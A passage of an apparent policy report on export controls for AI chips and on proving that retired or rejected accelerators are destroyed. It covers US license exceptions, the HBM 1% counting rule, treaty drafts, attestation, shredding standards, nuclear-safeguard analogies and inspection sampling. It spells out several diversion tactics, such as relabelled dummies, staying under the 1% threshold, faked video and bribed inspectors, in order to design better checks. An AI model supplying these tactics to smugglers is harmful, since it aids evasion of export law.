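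How much this matters depends on how many chips China can buy lawfully. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by May 11 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, none of which had shipped as of that month. If all of them shipped, the annual return rates of 0.5% to 7.5% used earlier would produce 4,400 to 66,000 returns a year. Each replacement under RPL would depend on someone destroying or returning the old chip.

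BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires an applicant for an H200 licence to have an independent American laboratory test a sample from each shipment. It also limits total shipments to China to half the number sold for use in the United States. A replacement sent under RPL isn't shipped under the original licence, so it may need no laboratory test and may not count towards the limit. The original licence could close this gap by requiring a licence for replacements too.

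### Who has to keep proof of destruction

RPL's special recordkeeping rule doesn't cover AI chips. It applies to explosives detectors, equipment that finds concealed objects, related software, and military items in the "600 series". For these items, the exporter must keep a certification that the old item was returned or destroyed, along with its location, the recipient's name and address, and the quantity shipped.

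Exporters that ship accelerators under a license exception must still keep records, normally for five years, because Section 740.1(f) makes every such export subject to the general recordkeeping rules in Part 762. An exporter that uses an exception also certifies that it has met the terms, and that certification is false if the exporter knows the old accelerator is still running.

An exporter of accelerators must comply with the destruction rule and keep the records it has, so the gap is narrower than it first appears. However, RPL doesn't specify a document that proves destruction, and the only evidence might be an email from the customer. Adding accelerators to the special list would give BIS a standard document to ask for, but the document could still be false, as Apple's dispute with its Canadian recycler showed.

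### Chips sent abroad for testing or repair

License Exception TMP covers temporary exports. Section 740.9(a)(6) allows goods to go abroad for inspection, testing, calibration or repair, except to countries that the United States lists as supporters of terrorism. This is the only part of TMP still available for controlled AI chips going to the countries of concern.

The exporter must bring the goods back as soon as practicable, and within a year. To keep them abroad longer, it must apply for permission at least 90 days before the year ends. To sell them there, it needs a licence. TMP isn't available if someone has ordered the goods before they ship.

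An inspector can use these rules to check the shipments from Vietnam to Hong Kong that C4ADS found. If a sender used the TMP exception to move chips from Taiwan to Vietnam for testing, the chips should have returned to Taiwan. Sending them on to a buyer in Hong Kong would break the exception's terms unless a licence covered the move. The trade data doesn't show which exception, if any, the senders relied on.

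Goods that are "consumed or destroyed in the normal course" of their authorized use don't have to come back. If an exporter sends 1,000 accelerators for testing and the contractor reports that it ruined 30, only 970 have to return. TMP doesn't require any particular form of proof that the 30 were destroyed. A dishonest contractor also has plenty of time, because a shipment isn't overdue until the one-year limit passes.

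### The 1% rule for memory

The clearest counting rule in American export law applies to high-bandwidth memory. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), the BIS rule that restricted exports of this memory to China, also created License Exception HBM. The exception allows certain memory to go to a packaging plant for use in a Chinese company's chip if the finished package stays below the limits on AI chips.

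Memory needs a licence when its bandwidth exceeds 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS’s December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*. BIS's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* sets an upper limit of 3.3 for the exception. Samsung's HBM2E, at about 3.7, is too fast to qualify, as is everything newer.

The exporter must have its headquarters in the United States or a close partner country, and no parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The chip's designer has to buy the memory directly, and the memory has to go straight to the packaging plant. Distributors can't take part. What happens next depends on where the packaging company has its headquarters:

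- If they are in the United States or one of two groups of partner countries, which include Taiwan, the plant confirms in writing to the chip's producer that it packaged the memory and sent it to the named designer. The rule requires no comparison of numbers.
- If they are elsewhere, the plant must send the finished packages back to the exporter. The exporter counts the stacks inside them and compares the total with the number it shipped.

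In the second case, a difference of more than 1% is a "red flag", a sign of possible diversion. The exporter can't send the packages on to the designer, or ship either party more memory for the designer, until it has resolved the difference. If it can't resolve it, it has 60 days from finding the difference to report the quantities and its attempts at an explanation to BIS.

For 100,000 stacks, the threshold is 1,000. If *h* stacks are lost honestly and *d* are diverted, the flag goes up when

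$$h + d > 1{,}000$$

| Honest losses | Diverted | Missing from the packages | Red flag? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 (2%) | Yes |
| 0 | 900 | 900 (0.9%) | No |
| 500 | 400 | 900 (0.9%) | No |
| 2,000 | 900 | 2,900 (2.9%) | Yes |

A plant that loses 2% of its stacks sets off the alarm even if nobody steals any. At a plant with no other losses, a thief can take 900 stacks without setting it off, enough for 112 accelerators at eight stacks each. If the plant received 100,000 stacks every month, the thief could take 10,800 a year.

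Packaging losses of 3% to 10%, the range used earlier for H100-class packages, would raise the flag on almost every shipment. Older memory in simpler packages may have lower losses. But if every shipment raises the flag, the exporter will get used to writing "assembly losses" as the explanation, and the plant in the last row of the table could use the same explanation to hide the 900 diverted stacks. The rule doesn't require anyone to return or destroy the failed packages, which would be the obvious way to test that explanation.

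Before the 1% threshold applies, the exporter has to confirm that the number of stacks in the packages "matches" the number it shipped. Read literally, an exporter with 900 missing stacks can't confirm a match, even though it has no red flag to resolve. BIS presumably treats a shortfall of up to 1% as a match, since the threshold would otherwise have little purpose.

The bigger limitation is that the rule doesn't cover most of the memory trade. Exporters need a licence for HBM only when it goes to China or another country under a US arms embargo, or to a company based in one. When SK hynix sends memory to TSMC for Nvidia's accelerators, the sale doesn't need this exception, so nobody has to make the 1% comparison. The rule wouldn't have covered the alleged CoAsia shipments either, since those involved HBM2E, a distributor, and a Taiwanese packaging company.

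The rule still appears to be in force. BIS's December 2025 text matches its February 2025 text, and the January 2026 rule on H200 licences amended other parts of the regulations. Lexaris' *15 CFR Part 740*, an online copy of the regulations, still lists the exception.

### Electronic waste that crosses a border

The Basel Convention, a treaty with more than 190 parties, regulates international trade in waste. Since January 1, 2025, its controls have covered all electronic waste rather than only the hazardous kind. Before a shipment leaves, the exporting country must notify the importing country and any country on the route, and obtain written consent. Everyone who takes charge of the load must sign a document that travels with it. The firm that disposes of the waste must tell the exporter and the exporting country's authorities when it has received the load and when it has finished disposing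 of it.

That final notice resembles a certificate of destruction, with the advantage that it goes to a government. But the convention counts recycling and recovery as "disposal", so a notice of completed disposal doesn't prove that anyone shredded the chips. Officials who enforce the convention look for toxic waste and missing consent, and they have no particular reason to check whether a processor in the load still works.

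The convention also doesn't treat a used server as waste if the owner is selling it for further use. Its guidelines ask exporters to support that claim with evidence such as test results. A dealer avoiding the waste rules this way would hold papers showing that the accelerators work, which would also interest an export-control officer. A smuggler would probably avoid both the waste paperwork and the test records by declaring the goods as something else.

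The United States signed the convention but never ratified it. Parties generally can't trade this waste with a non-party unless they have a separate agreement, so stopping a container of American e-waste is mainly up to the receiving country. Basel Action Network's estimate of container exports from January 2023 to February 2025 doesn't show whether the new rules work, because 24 of those 26 months came before the rules took effect.

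### The Chip Security Act

A bill in Congress would require chipmakers to learn more about where their products are. According to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Chip Security Act*, the House version dates from May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten text 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026, but Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote.

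The bill isn't law. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported that senators planned to add it to the annual defence bill. By mid-October, the House had passed its version of the defence bill, and the Senate's was a committee text (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). On December 1, Lau and colleagues wrote that lawmakers were still circulating revised wording for the final bill. The House leaders of both parties supported adding some kind of chip restrictions.

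The wording of the proposed Chip Security Act has changed over time. PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act* summarizes the Senate version, which would give exporters 180 days to fit controlled chips with a way to verify their location. Exporters would also have to tell the Commerce Department if a chip had been diverted, tampered with or moved from the place named in its licence.

Accounts of the House committee's text differ. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) describes a lighter version that doesn't require tracking technology or a remote off-switch. Commerce would have a year to write rules on reporting unauthorized movements and changes of end user, existing security practices could count towards compliance, and the Commerce Secretary could waive some requirements. But a release from the House's China committee, carried in Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes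 Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, describes location verification as mandatory. Both accounts could be right if companies must verify locations but can choose how.

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a way to check a chip's location without new hardware. A server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, which replies with proof of its identity. Because the reply can't travel faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American research group, estimates that this would take 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Industry groups called the bill's tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a study of whether they were feasible. Some critics also doubt that the 180-day deadline can be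 met, because major changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years.

Location checks can't distinguish a destroyed chip from a working one that someone has disconnected from the internet, because neither responds. If the owner has reported the chip as scrap, nobody will be suspicious when it doesn't respond. But a response from a chip declared destroyed would be very strong evidence of a false report, so it would be worth continuing to check scrapped chips.

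The proposed duty to report changes of end user could be more useful for retired equipment. When a foreign data centre sells its old accelerators, the end user changes, and at present the chipmaker may never learn of the sale. The duty's usefulness would depend heavily on its final wording, since a chipmaker can report only what its customers tell it or its own checks reveal.

### Draft international agreements

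No AI agreement now in force sets rules for destroying chips. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, for example, concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and doesn't regulate hardware.

Some researchers have drafted treaties that would require AI chips to be tracked. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI, published one in November 2025. It would require countries to move large groups of AI chips into declared, monitored facilities, and new chips to be tracked from the factory until installation. A group would count as large at the equivalent of about 16 H100s, or two ordinary servers. That threshold is low enough that even a few false scrap reports could matter.

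A treaty that keeps a register of AI chips needs a rule for removing them. Otherwise a government could report its chips as broken and move them to a secret site. Nuclear safeguards agreements could serve as a model. Under the standard agreement, safeguards on nuclear material end only when the International Atomic Energy Agency determines that the material has been consumed, has been diluted too much for any relevant use, or has become "practicably irrecoverable". An equivalent rule for chips would keep every broken or retired accelerator on the register until inspectors accepted that it could no longer compute.

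### Scrap that never crosses a border

Most of the rules above apply only when something is exported. Suppose a data centre in Texas records 1,000 working accelerators as scrap and its recycler sells them to a dealer in California. Export law doesn't require any of these companies to report the sale or prove that the chips were destroyed. The export rules apply once someone ships the chips abroad, but by then the data centre's records already list them as scrap.

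If a plant in Taiwan scraps a rejected die locally, neither RPL nor the Basel Convention requires a record of what happened to it. American rules can apply to later sales of foreign-made chips, but they depend on the product and its destination, so they don't apply to a rejected die while it sits in a scrap bin.

Ordinary laws against theft and fraud still apply, as do contracts between owners and recyclers, but enforcing them usually depends on a victim who notices a loss and complains. An owner who secretly sells its own "scrapped" accelerators inside the country may not have broken any of the rules described here.

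| Exit | What the law requires | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Die or package rejected at the factory | No general duty to prove destruction | Whether the part was really faulty, and where it went |
| HBM lost in packaging for a Chinese designer | A comparison with a 1% threshold, at some plants | The fate of failed stacks, and all newer memory |
| Accelerator replaced abroad under RPL | Destruction or return of the old part | What counts as proof |
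| Accelerator replaced inside the United States | Only what the contract requires | Whether the old unit still exists |
| Accelerator sent abroad for testing under TMP | Return within a year, unless destroyed in testing | Proof that the missing units were destroyed |
| Retired server sold inside the United States | No report or licence in most cases | The new owner's identity |
| Retired server exported as waste | Consent under the Basel Convention, between its parties | Whether the accelerators still work |

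## What would prove that a particular chip has been destroyed?

US export law sometimes requires a company to destroy an old accelerator, but it doesn't define proof of destruction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a stricter rule. Broken, defective and surplus AI chips would count as working chips until an international technical body had arranged to certify their destruction. Countries could not destroy chips without oversight, and nobody could resell their parts without the body's permission. The draft leaves the details of destruction to an annex that it doesn't include.

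Whoever writes that annex will need evidence on four points:

| What to prove | Question | How someone could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Is this the unit on the list? | Put the listed unit's label on a dead one |
| Completeness | Are the computing die and all the HBM stacks inside? | Take out the memory first |
| Custody | Did anyone swap the unit after the check? | Exchange crates on the way to the shredder |
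| Irreversibility | Could anyone still use what is left? | Run the shredder at a coarse setting |

A diverter has to cheat on only one of the four points. If inspectors would catch 99% of attempts on three of them and 60% on the fourth, a well-informed diverter will choose the fourth, and the procedure as a whole will catch 60% of attempts.

### Labels, markings and keys

A serial number on a label doesn't prove a module's identity, because labels can be moved, as the defendants in the Supermicro case allegedly did when they put them on dummies. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, tell inspectors to check labels for tampering, and suggest using serial numbers as a first screen and then confirming identity electronically.

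Makers usually also mark the package itself, often by laser, with a model code and a production date. These marks are harder to move than a sticker, but counterfeiters have long sanded the marks off much cheaper chips and printed new ones.

Software can read the identifier in a chip's fuses when the chip is on. A plain number is easy to copy, though, and smugglers have already changed the serial numbers that a server's operating system displays. *Attestation* is stronger because the chip proves that it holds a secret:

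1. The inspector sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its silicon.
3. The inspector checks the signature against the public key that the maker recorded for that unit.

A recording of an old answer is useless because the random number is new each time. But a dummy with a hidden network connection could forward the number to the real accelerator in another country and pass back its answer. The inspector can prevent this by plugging the module into a test bench with no other connections. The inspector can also time the answer, as in location checks. An answer relayed through optical fibre from 1,000 kilometres away would arrive about 10 milliseconds late, a delay the inspector can detect if they know how long the chip normally takes to sign.

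Physical fingerprints rely on random variation in manufacturing. Under magnification, the surface of each package shows its own pattern of scratches, grains and laser marks. A factory would photograph a small area of every unit, and an inspector would later photograph the same area and compare the two images. The start-up values of a chip's built-in memory can also serve as a fingerprint, but only if the chip is powered on.

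The risk of a false match depends on how many records the inspector compares the fingerprint against. Suppose two different chips match by accident once in a million comparisons. If the inspector checks a module only against the record for its claimed serial number, the chance of accepting a random substitute is one in a million. If the inspector instead searches a registry of ten million chips for anything similar, they should expect about ten false matches.

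| Evidence | Works on a dead chip? | How a forger could beat it |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Yes | Move or reprint it |
| Package marking | Yes, unless damaged | Grind it off and engrave another |
| Number read from fuses | Usually not | Fake the reading in software |
| Attestation | Usually not | Extract the key, or relay the question to the real chip |
| Surface fingerprint | Yes, unless damaged | Alter the factory's record |
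| Memory start-up pattern | No | Alter the factory's record |

### A dead chip can't answer

Attestation is the best test of a chip's identity, but it only works if the chip turns on, and many accelerators written off as scrap don't. Someone passing off a dummy can therefore easily claim that it doesn't respond because it is broken.

Some failed modules can still attest. If only the circuit board has failed, a workshop could move the package to a good board or a test fixture, where it should be able to attest. Some faulty packages might also attest, because a chip with a dead memory stack can still have a working security circuit. An annex could therefore require inspectors to test a module on their own equipment before accepting that it is dead.

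Modules that don't respond electronically have to be identified from marks and images. Silicon lets near-infrared light through, so a suitable camera can photograph some of the wiring from the back of a die. X-rays show the outlines of the dies and their connections. Both methods can reveal a block of metal or a cheap processor in an H100's packaging, but they identify the model, not the individual unit. A laboratory can also open the chip and look under an electron microscope for the fuses that store its identity. This is slow and expensive, and makers design some types of fuse so that the stored value is hard to see.

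The most convincing dummy is a dead accelerator of the same model, because it has the right size, weight and wiring. Smugglers could find one among the chips already smuggled into China. Epoch AI estimates that there are 466,000 of these physical chips, and if they fail at 0.45% a year, about 2,100 die each year without a warranty claim. The rate comes from a study, cited by Avellar and Grunewald, of 1,056 A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing centre, and it counts units that staff physically replaced. A smuggler could bring a dead unit out of China, give it the markings of a working accelerator in Malaysia, present it for destruction, and then sell the working one.

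Only a mark unique to the chip, matched to a factory record, can expose that swap. The test also produces false alarms, because heat and cleaning can change a chip's surface. If it wrongly rejected 2% of genuine units, the 5,000 to 75,000 returns a year per million accelerators would cause 100 to 1,500 disputes a year.

### Is everything still inside?

Weighing a shredded module is almost useless for checking that all of it is there. An H100's computing die covers 814 square millimetres and is roughly 0.8 millimetres thick, so it weighs about 1.5 grams. Six HBM stacks together weigh about 1.1 grams. The die and stacks therefore make up about 0.13% of a 2-kilogram module, which is less than a shredder is likely to lose as dust.

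X-rays taken before destruction can show whether each memory position holds a stack, with its thousands of vertical connections, or a blank piece of silicon. An inspector needs the maker's parts list to read the image, because some genuine accelerators, such as the A100, have an empty or blank position. X-rays can't show whether a stack works, so a thief could replace a working stack with a dead one. If the accelerator still turns on, checking how much memory it detects makes that swap harder.

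These checks lose their value if someone can open the crate afterwards. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes chain-of-custody records among the ways to track chips, with companies documenting every transfer and period of storage. Numbered seals add physical evidence if someone tampers with the crate. The most reliable arrangement is to repeat the identity check within sight of the shredder and keep the module in view until it goes in, because any swap would then have to happen in front of a witness.

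### From a blown fuse to 2-millimetre fragments

The cheapest way to disable an accelerator is electronic. A maker could build in a retirement fuse that permanently shuts off the computing blocks but leaves the security circuit running. The chip could then sign a statement that it had been retired, proving both its identity and the loss of its computing function. No current accelerator is known to have such a fuse. The fuse would also leave the HBM intact, and it wouldn't work on a chip that doesn't turn on.

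Breaking the circuit board destroys very little of value, because repair workshops already move chip packages from one board to another. Crushing is better, but a press can crack the computing die and leave a memory stack beside it intact. Shredding works only if the pieces are small enough.

An H100's die measures roughly 26 by 31 millimetres and an HBM stack about 10 by 11. A shredder that cuts scrap into 50-millimetre pieces could let a whole die through, and one set to 20 millimetres could let through an HBM stack worth thousands of dollars. A 2-millimetre shredder would cut the die into about 200 pieces, none of which could work as a processor.

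US government standards for destroying electronics are mostly designed to protect data. The National Security Agency's *Storage Device Sanitization Manual* (NSA, 2026) covers equipment that may have stored classified information, and supports the Defense Department's manual on protecting that information (DoD Manual 5200.01, volume 3). For solid-state devices, the NSA accepts disintegration in a machine from its approved list or incineration above 500 °C. Before listing a machine, the NSA tests it on a random assortment of solid-state devices (NSA, 2021). Such machines are usually designed to produce particles of about 2 millimetres.

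But the NSA also accepts a third method for two common kinds of memory, DRAM and SRAM, which is to remove all power, including any backup battery, for an hour. HBM is a form of DRAM, and an accelerator's built-in memory is mostly SRAM. Any small chip that stores firmware permanently would still have to be disintegrated or burned, but the H100 itself could meet the data standard after an hour without power. The same manual defines sanitization as a process that leaves a device inoperable, which removing the power doesn't do.

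Two of the manual's instructions would make chips harder to count. Users have to remove labels that show previous use or classification before they destroy a device, and they should destroy devices in bulk and mix the debris. These steps protect secrets but prevent anyone from matching fragments to a particular unit. An inspector would have to identify each unit before its labels came off.

The Defense Department's demilitarization rules for its own surplus property come closer because they are based on whether anyone can use the equipment again. Code D requires destroying an item and its components so that nobody can restore them. Goods under Commerce Department export control, including AI accelerators, generally get code Q, which requires mutilation abroad but not always inside the United States. The certificate normally needs signatures from the person who certifies the work and another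 person who verifies it.

| Method | What may survive | Enough for a chip count? |
|---|---|---|
| Retirement fuse | All the HBM | Only if someone also destroys the memory |
| Broken circuit board | The whole package | No |
| Crushing | Some memory stacks | Only after an inspection of every part |
| Shredding to 20–50 mm | Whole stacks, perhaps a whole die | No |
| Disintegration to 2 mm | Fragments | Yes |
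| Incineration above 500 °C | The outline of the die, probably with ruined wiring | Needs a test of whether circuits survive |

The 500 °C threshold is for sanitizing storage devices, and silicon doesn't melt until about 1,414 °C. Heat that destroys solder and plastic probably ruins an accelerator too, but an annex shouldn't be based on that assumption. Approved disintegrators may also be too small for a complete module with its metal parts. Operators might have to remove the package first, which creates another opportunity for a swap.

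### When nuclear inspectors let material go

It took years to set numerical criteria for the "practicably irrecoverable" test in nuclear safeguards agreements. According to *Unresolved-issues concerning the final disposal of nuclear material discards*, experts at International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) meetings in 1989 failed to agree on several major issues, including whether anyone could recover material from highly radioactive waste. The IAEA adopted a policy in mid-1994. *Termination of international safeguards on nuclear material discards* explains that before safeguards end, the agency must approve how the waste has been handled and determine that its type, treatment and concentration meet set criteria. The agency also asks the country to report later movements of the waste.

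Hogue, Moran and colleagues, in *Algorithm for Establishing Safeguards Termination Concentration Limits*, propose a formula for the highest concentration that inspectors should release:

$$T = c\,W\sum_{p=1}^{5} k_p E_p H_p V_p$$

*T* is the limit, in grams of nuclear material per tonne of waste. The sum covers the five steps needed to recover the material: unpacking, grinding, dissolving, purifying and converting it to an oxide. For each step, *k* is its share of the work, and *E* is the effort compared with the same step for uranium ore, which scores 100. *H* rises with the radiation hazard and *V* with the volume to process. *W* reflects how much of the material a bomb would need, from 8 kilograms for plutonium to 10,000 for natural uranium. The constant *c* makes the limit for ore 1,000 grams per tonne.

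For natural uranium locked in a ceramic, for example, unpacking scores 200 with a weight of 0.05, and grinding scores 250 with a weight of 0.35. The other steps score 100, as for ore. If the weights add up to one, and hazard and volume are the same as for ore, the total effort is 100 + (0.05 × 100) + (0.35 × 150) = 157.5. Inspectors could then release ceramic waste containing up to 1,575 grams of uranium per tonne. Cement is harder than ore only at the unpacking step, so its limit would be 1,050 grams per tonne. The scores are provisional and come from expert judgment.

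Experts who advised the IAEA in 2016 said that recovering enriched uranium or plutonium from waste should take ten times the effort of producing it from ore. A rule for chips could use the same logic and release the remains once recovering a working accelerator costs more than getting one some other way. At the unofficial Chinese price of about $112,500 for an H200, a tenfold margin would require recovery to cost about $1.1 million. A module with a broken board would fail this test, since Shenzhen workshops charge at most $2,800 for a repair. Fragments of 2 millimetres would pass it however much an H200 cost.

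The bookkeeping for nuclear material is also worth copying. A "measured discard" is nuclear material that an operator has measured, or estimated from measurements, and disposed of in a form unfit for further nuclear use. After the IAEA agrees to end safeguards on it, the country reports an inventory change that takes it off the facility's books. Material that seems unrecoverable for now but is still in storage goes in a separate category, "retained waste". Failed accelerators awaiting destruction belong in a similar category. They should still count as stock, the *S* in the balance described at the start, and become declared exits only after an inspector accepts their destruction.

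Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *§ 75.28 Termination from IAEA safeguards* (2018), the US government asks the IAEA to end safeguards on nuclear material, the IAEA may agree, and the commission then tells the licence holders. The party that wants to get rid of the material therefore doesn't make the decision, whereas a recycler that writes its own certificate of destruction handles every step itself.

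Nuclear inspectors can measure radiation from a sealed drum and detect particles from uranium enrichment some distance away. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) says there is no obvious equivalent for AI. Ground silicon from an H200 looks much like ground silicon from an old memory stick. Nuclear inspectors can also count mostly by weight, because one kilogram of plutonium can stand in for another of the same quality, while a chip inspector has to match each object to one line on a list.

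Nobody can rebuild a processor from 2-millimetre fragments, whereas a patient government could extract plutonium from glass. But shredding also destroys the evidence. If doubts arise later, inspectors have only the records made before the chip was shredded, while they could go back and measure a drum of nuclear waste again.

### Designs that make a stolen chip useless

Proof of destruction would matter less if a stolen reject or a falsely retired accelerator didn't work. Researchers have proposed locking dies at the factory, under names such as "hardware metering". A typical scheme has four steps:

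1. Each die leaves the foundry locked, with a random identity of its own.
2. The testing plant sends the identity and the test results to the chip's designer.
3. If the die passes, the designer issues an unlocking code that works only for that die.
4. The plant burns the code into the die's fuses.

The designer then knows how many dies it has unlocked, without relying on the plant's count. If a worker records a good die as a failure and takes it home, the die is still locked. The best time to unlock is after the final test of the whole module, since that also covers packages that someone falsely rejects late in production.

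Locking wouldn't stop false warranty claims or resale by recyclers, because those accelerators are already unlocked. It wouldn't protect the memory in rejected packages either, unless the memory makers built a lock into the HBM. Attackers have broken several academic locking schemes, often by comparing a chip's design with an unlocked copy of the chip. The designer's staff could also issue unlock codes for dies recorded as failed.

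Firmware could address later exits by refusing to run on a chip whose identifier is on a list of retired units. The owner of a smuggled accelerator could avoid this by never installing the update that contains the list. The maker would also need a way to take units off the list, because a repair centre may honestly refurbish a module that another company scrapped, and the buyer would otherwise have a module that doesn't run.

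Licences avoid the update problem because the chip stops unless it receives permission. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes "offline licensing", in which a chip uses up its licence as it performs operations and then slows down or shuts off. If a licence covered 30 days of full use and the maker stopped issuing licences for units declared destroyed, a thief would get at most a month of full-speed computing, which is under 2% of a five-year working life.

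Licensing depends on protecting the licence circuit from the chip's owner. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) call robust tamper protection essential, possibly strong enough to withstand attacks by governments. According to CNAS, commercial security features aren't usually designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker who has the hardware in hand. A Chinese buyer of smuggled accelerators fits that description quite well. Customers may also object to a processor that someone else can switch off, and Nvidia publicly rejected "kill switches" in August 2025. Even if makers adopted licensing now, many of the accelerators already sold would probably never get it.

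### Who watches, and from where

An inspector could visit the site to witness the destruction, cameras could record it, or the owner could send the failed modules to a central plant where it would be witnessed.

Cost is a problem mainly for small sites. At 0.45% a year, a data centre with 10,000 accelerators replaces about 45. If two inspectors visit once a year at an assumed $3,000 each, the cost is about $133 per module. A site with 1,000 accelerators replaces four or five, so the same visit costs about $1,300 per module. A central plant serving one million accelerators would receive 4,500 modules a year, or 18 per working day. Assuming the plant costs $500,000 a year to run and each module costs $150 to ship, the total would be about $260 per module. All of these amounts are small compared with the price of an accelerator.

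Filming is the cheapest option, but Avellar and Grunewald warn that someone could use AI to replace a live feed with a synthetic one. They suggest cameras that carry a cryptographic certificate proving which device made the recording, each placed in view of another camera. The auditor should control the video connection and make unexpected requests, such as asking staff to hold up a code. Nuclear inspectors can also use a laser curtain, which scans the space around guarded items and detects movement. Cameras wouldn't expose a well-made dummy, so filming suits modules that an inspector has already identified and sealed.

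Destroying a module at a central site allows the best check of its identity, because the inspectors use their own X-ray machine and test bench. But the module has to travel, and the owner can swap it before sealing the box. Avellar and Grunewald propose that owners send randomly chosen working accelerators to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office within 24 to 48 hours, to show that the chips are still in the country. The same posts could collect failed modules, although they would need secure storage and trained staff. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections and random returns as highly effective for checking location, and video as moderately effective, but they did not assess any of the three as proof of destruction.

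Bribery is the biggest risk, because a pallet of a hundred working H200s, at $112,500 each, would sell for more than $11 million. A diverter could pay two inspectors a million dollars each and still make money. Two witnesses with different employers are harder to corrupt than one, especially if they learn of the assignment only the day before. Filming the destruction adds a reviewer whose name the diverter doesn't know. One corrupt team could do more damage at a central plant than at any single data centre, because the same small staff handles every valuable unit.

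The Bureau of Industry and Security is unlikely to have enough inspectors for all of this. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even the $450 million requested for the bureau in fiscal year 2027 would close its resource gap, and suggest using accredited private auditors. No accreditation system exists yet. If the companies under inspection paid the auditors, an auditor who found too many problems might lose customers.

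Confidentiality matters most at factories. A witness who counts rejected packages learns the yield, which foundries guard closely. The foundry could give the exact figures to a government auditor, who would tell everyone else only whether the count balanced. Data centre operators have other concerns, such as strangers near customers' equipment and cameras that record the layout. Sending modules to a central plant for destruction avoids both.

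| | Witnessed on site | Filmed | Central plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative cost per module | $133 at a large site, about $1,300 at a small one | Lowest once the cameras are in place | About $260 |
| What outsiders see | The inside of the site | The area in view of the cameras | The modules and their number |
| Main way to cheat | Bribe the witnesses | Present a dummy or fake the video | Swap the module before shipping, or bribe the staff |

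### A record for one failed module

American nuclear sites already write detailed requests before ending controls on material. According to EFCOG's *Termination of Safeguards Controls Best Business Practices* (2014), a guide from a group of US Energy Department contractors, a request often describes the material, its measured values and how the site obtained those values. It also covers the disposal plan and how the site will protect the material until removal.

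The record below adapts that approach to an invented case. A data centre has replaced an H200 module that no longer turns on, and the old one goes to a central plant. An H200 has one computing die and six HBM stacks.

| Entry | What the record contains | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Listed unit | Serial number, maker's key record, repair case number, serial number of the replacement | Identity |
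| Reason for exit | No response on the owner's server | Reason for the exit |
| Book status | Stock, awaiting destruction | Keeps the unit in the count |
| Shipment | Two numbered seals, both intact on arrival nine days later | Custody |
| Electronic test | No answer on two of the plant's own benches, so no attestation | Identity unconfirmed so far |
| Physical test | Package marking agrees with the list; surface image matches the factory's image for this serial number | Identity |
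| X-ray | One computing die and six stacks, all with the expected connections | Completeness |
| Last check | Second surface image four minutes before destruction, with the module on camera throughout | Custody |
| Destruction | Package disintegrated; all the debris passes through a 2-millimetre sieve | Irreversibility |
| Witnesses | Two signatures from different employers, and the name of the later film reviewer | Guards against bribery |
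| Remaining doubt | Identity depends on the factory image alone | Tells an auditor where to look |
| Book entry | Stock falls by one, declared exits rise by one, unexplained difference unchanged | The balance |
| Registry | Identifier marked as retired | Refusal of any later licence |

Without the factory image, the record would show that somebody destroyed a complete H200 but not which one. A cautious auditor would then list the serial number as "destruction unconfirmed" and keep counting the chip as existing. This is the likelier result when a module already in use today fails, because makers don't appear to share surface images of their accelerators with anyone outside the company.

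## How many declared losses must an inspector check, and what can be caught later?

Inspectors who can't examine every unit a site declares destroyed can check a random sample. The sample size they need depends mainly on the smallest number of false declarations they want to be able to detect.

### The sampling formula

Suppose a site declares *N* units lost and *k* of those declarations are false, because the box is empty or holds something other than the listed unit. An inspector opens *n* boxes at random. There are C(*N*, *n*) ways to choose them, and C(*N* − *k*, *n*) of those choices miss every false unit, so the chance of finding at least one is

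$$P = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-k}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

If a site declares 1,000 losses and 50 are false, an inspector needs to check about 60 to have a 95% chance of finding a false one. If only 10 are false, the number rises to about 260.

Nuclear inspectors use a simpler approximation, which the IAEA (2022) gives in its safeguards glossary:

$$n = N\left(1 - \beta^{1/D}\right)$$

Here β is the acceptable chance of missing every falsified item, and *D* is the smallest number of falsified items that would yield an amount that matters. For nuclear material, *D* is a target weight divided by the weight in each container, while for accelerators it is a number of chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty treats about 16 H100s as a large group, so an inspector enforcing it might set *D* at 16. The table applies the formula to 1,000 declared losses.

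| False units | Checks for a 50% chance | For 90% | For 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14 | 46 | 59 |
| 16 | 43 | 135 | 171 |
| 10 | 67 | 206 | 259 |
| 1 | 500 | 900 | 950 |

The IAEA calls a 50% chance of detection "medium" verification and a 90% chance "high". Krieger and Burr compare this kind of shortcut with the exact calculation in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*. In the 50-unit and 10-unit cases above, the shortcut gives only one or two more checks than necessary.

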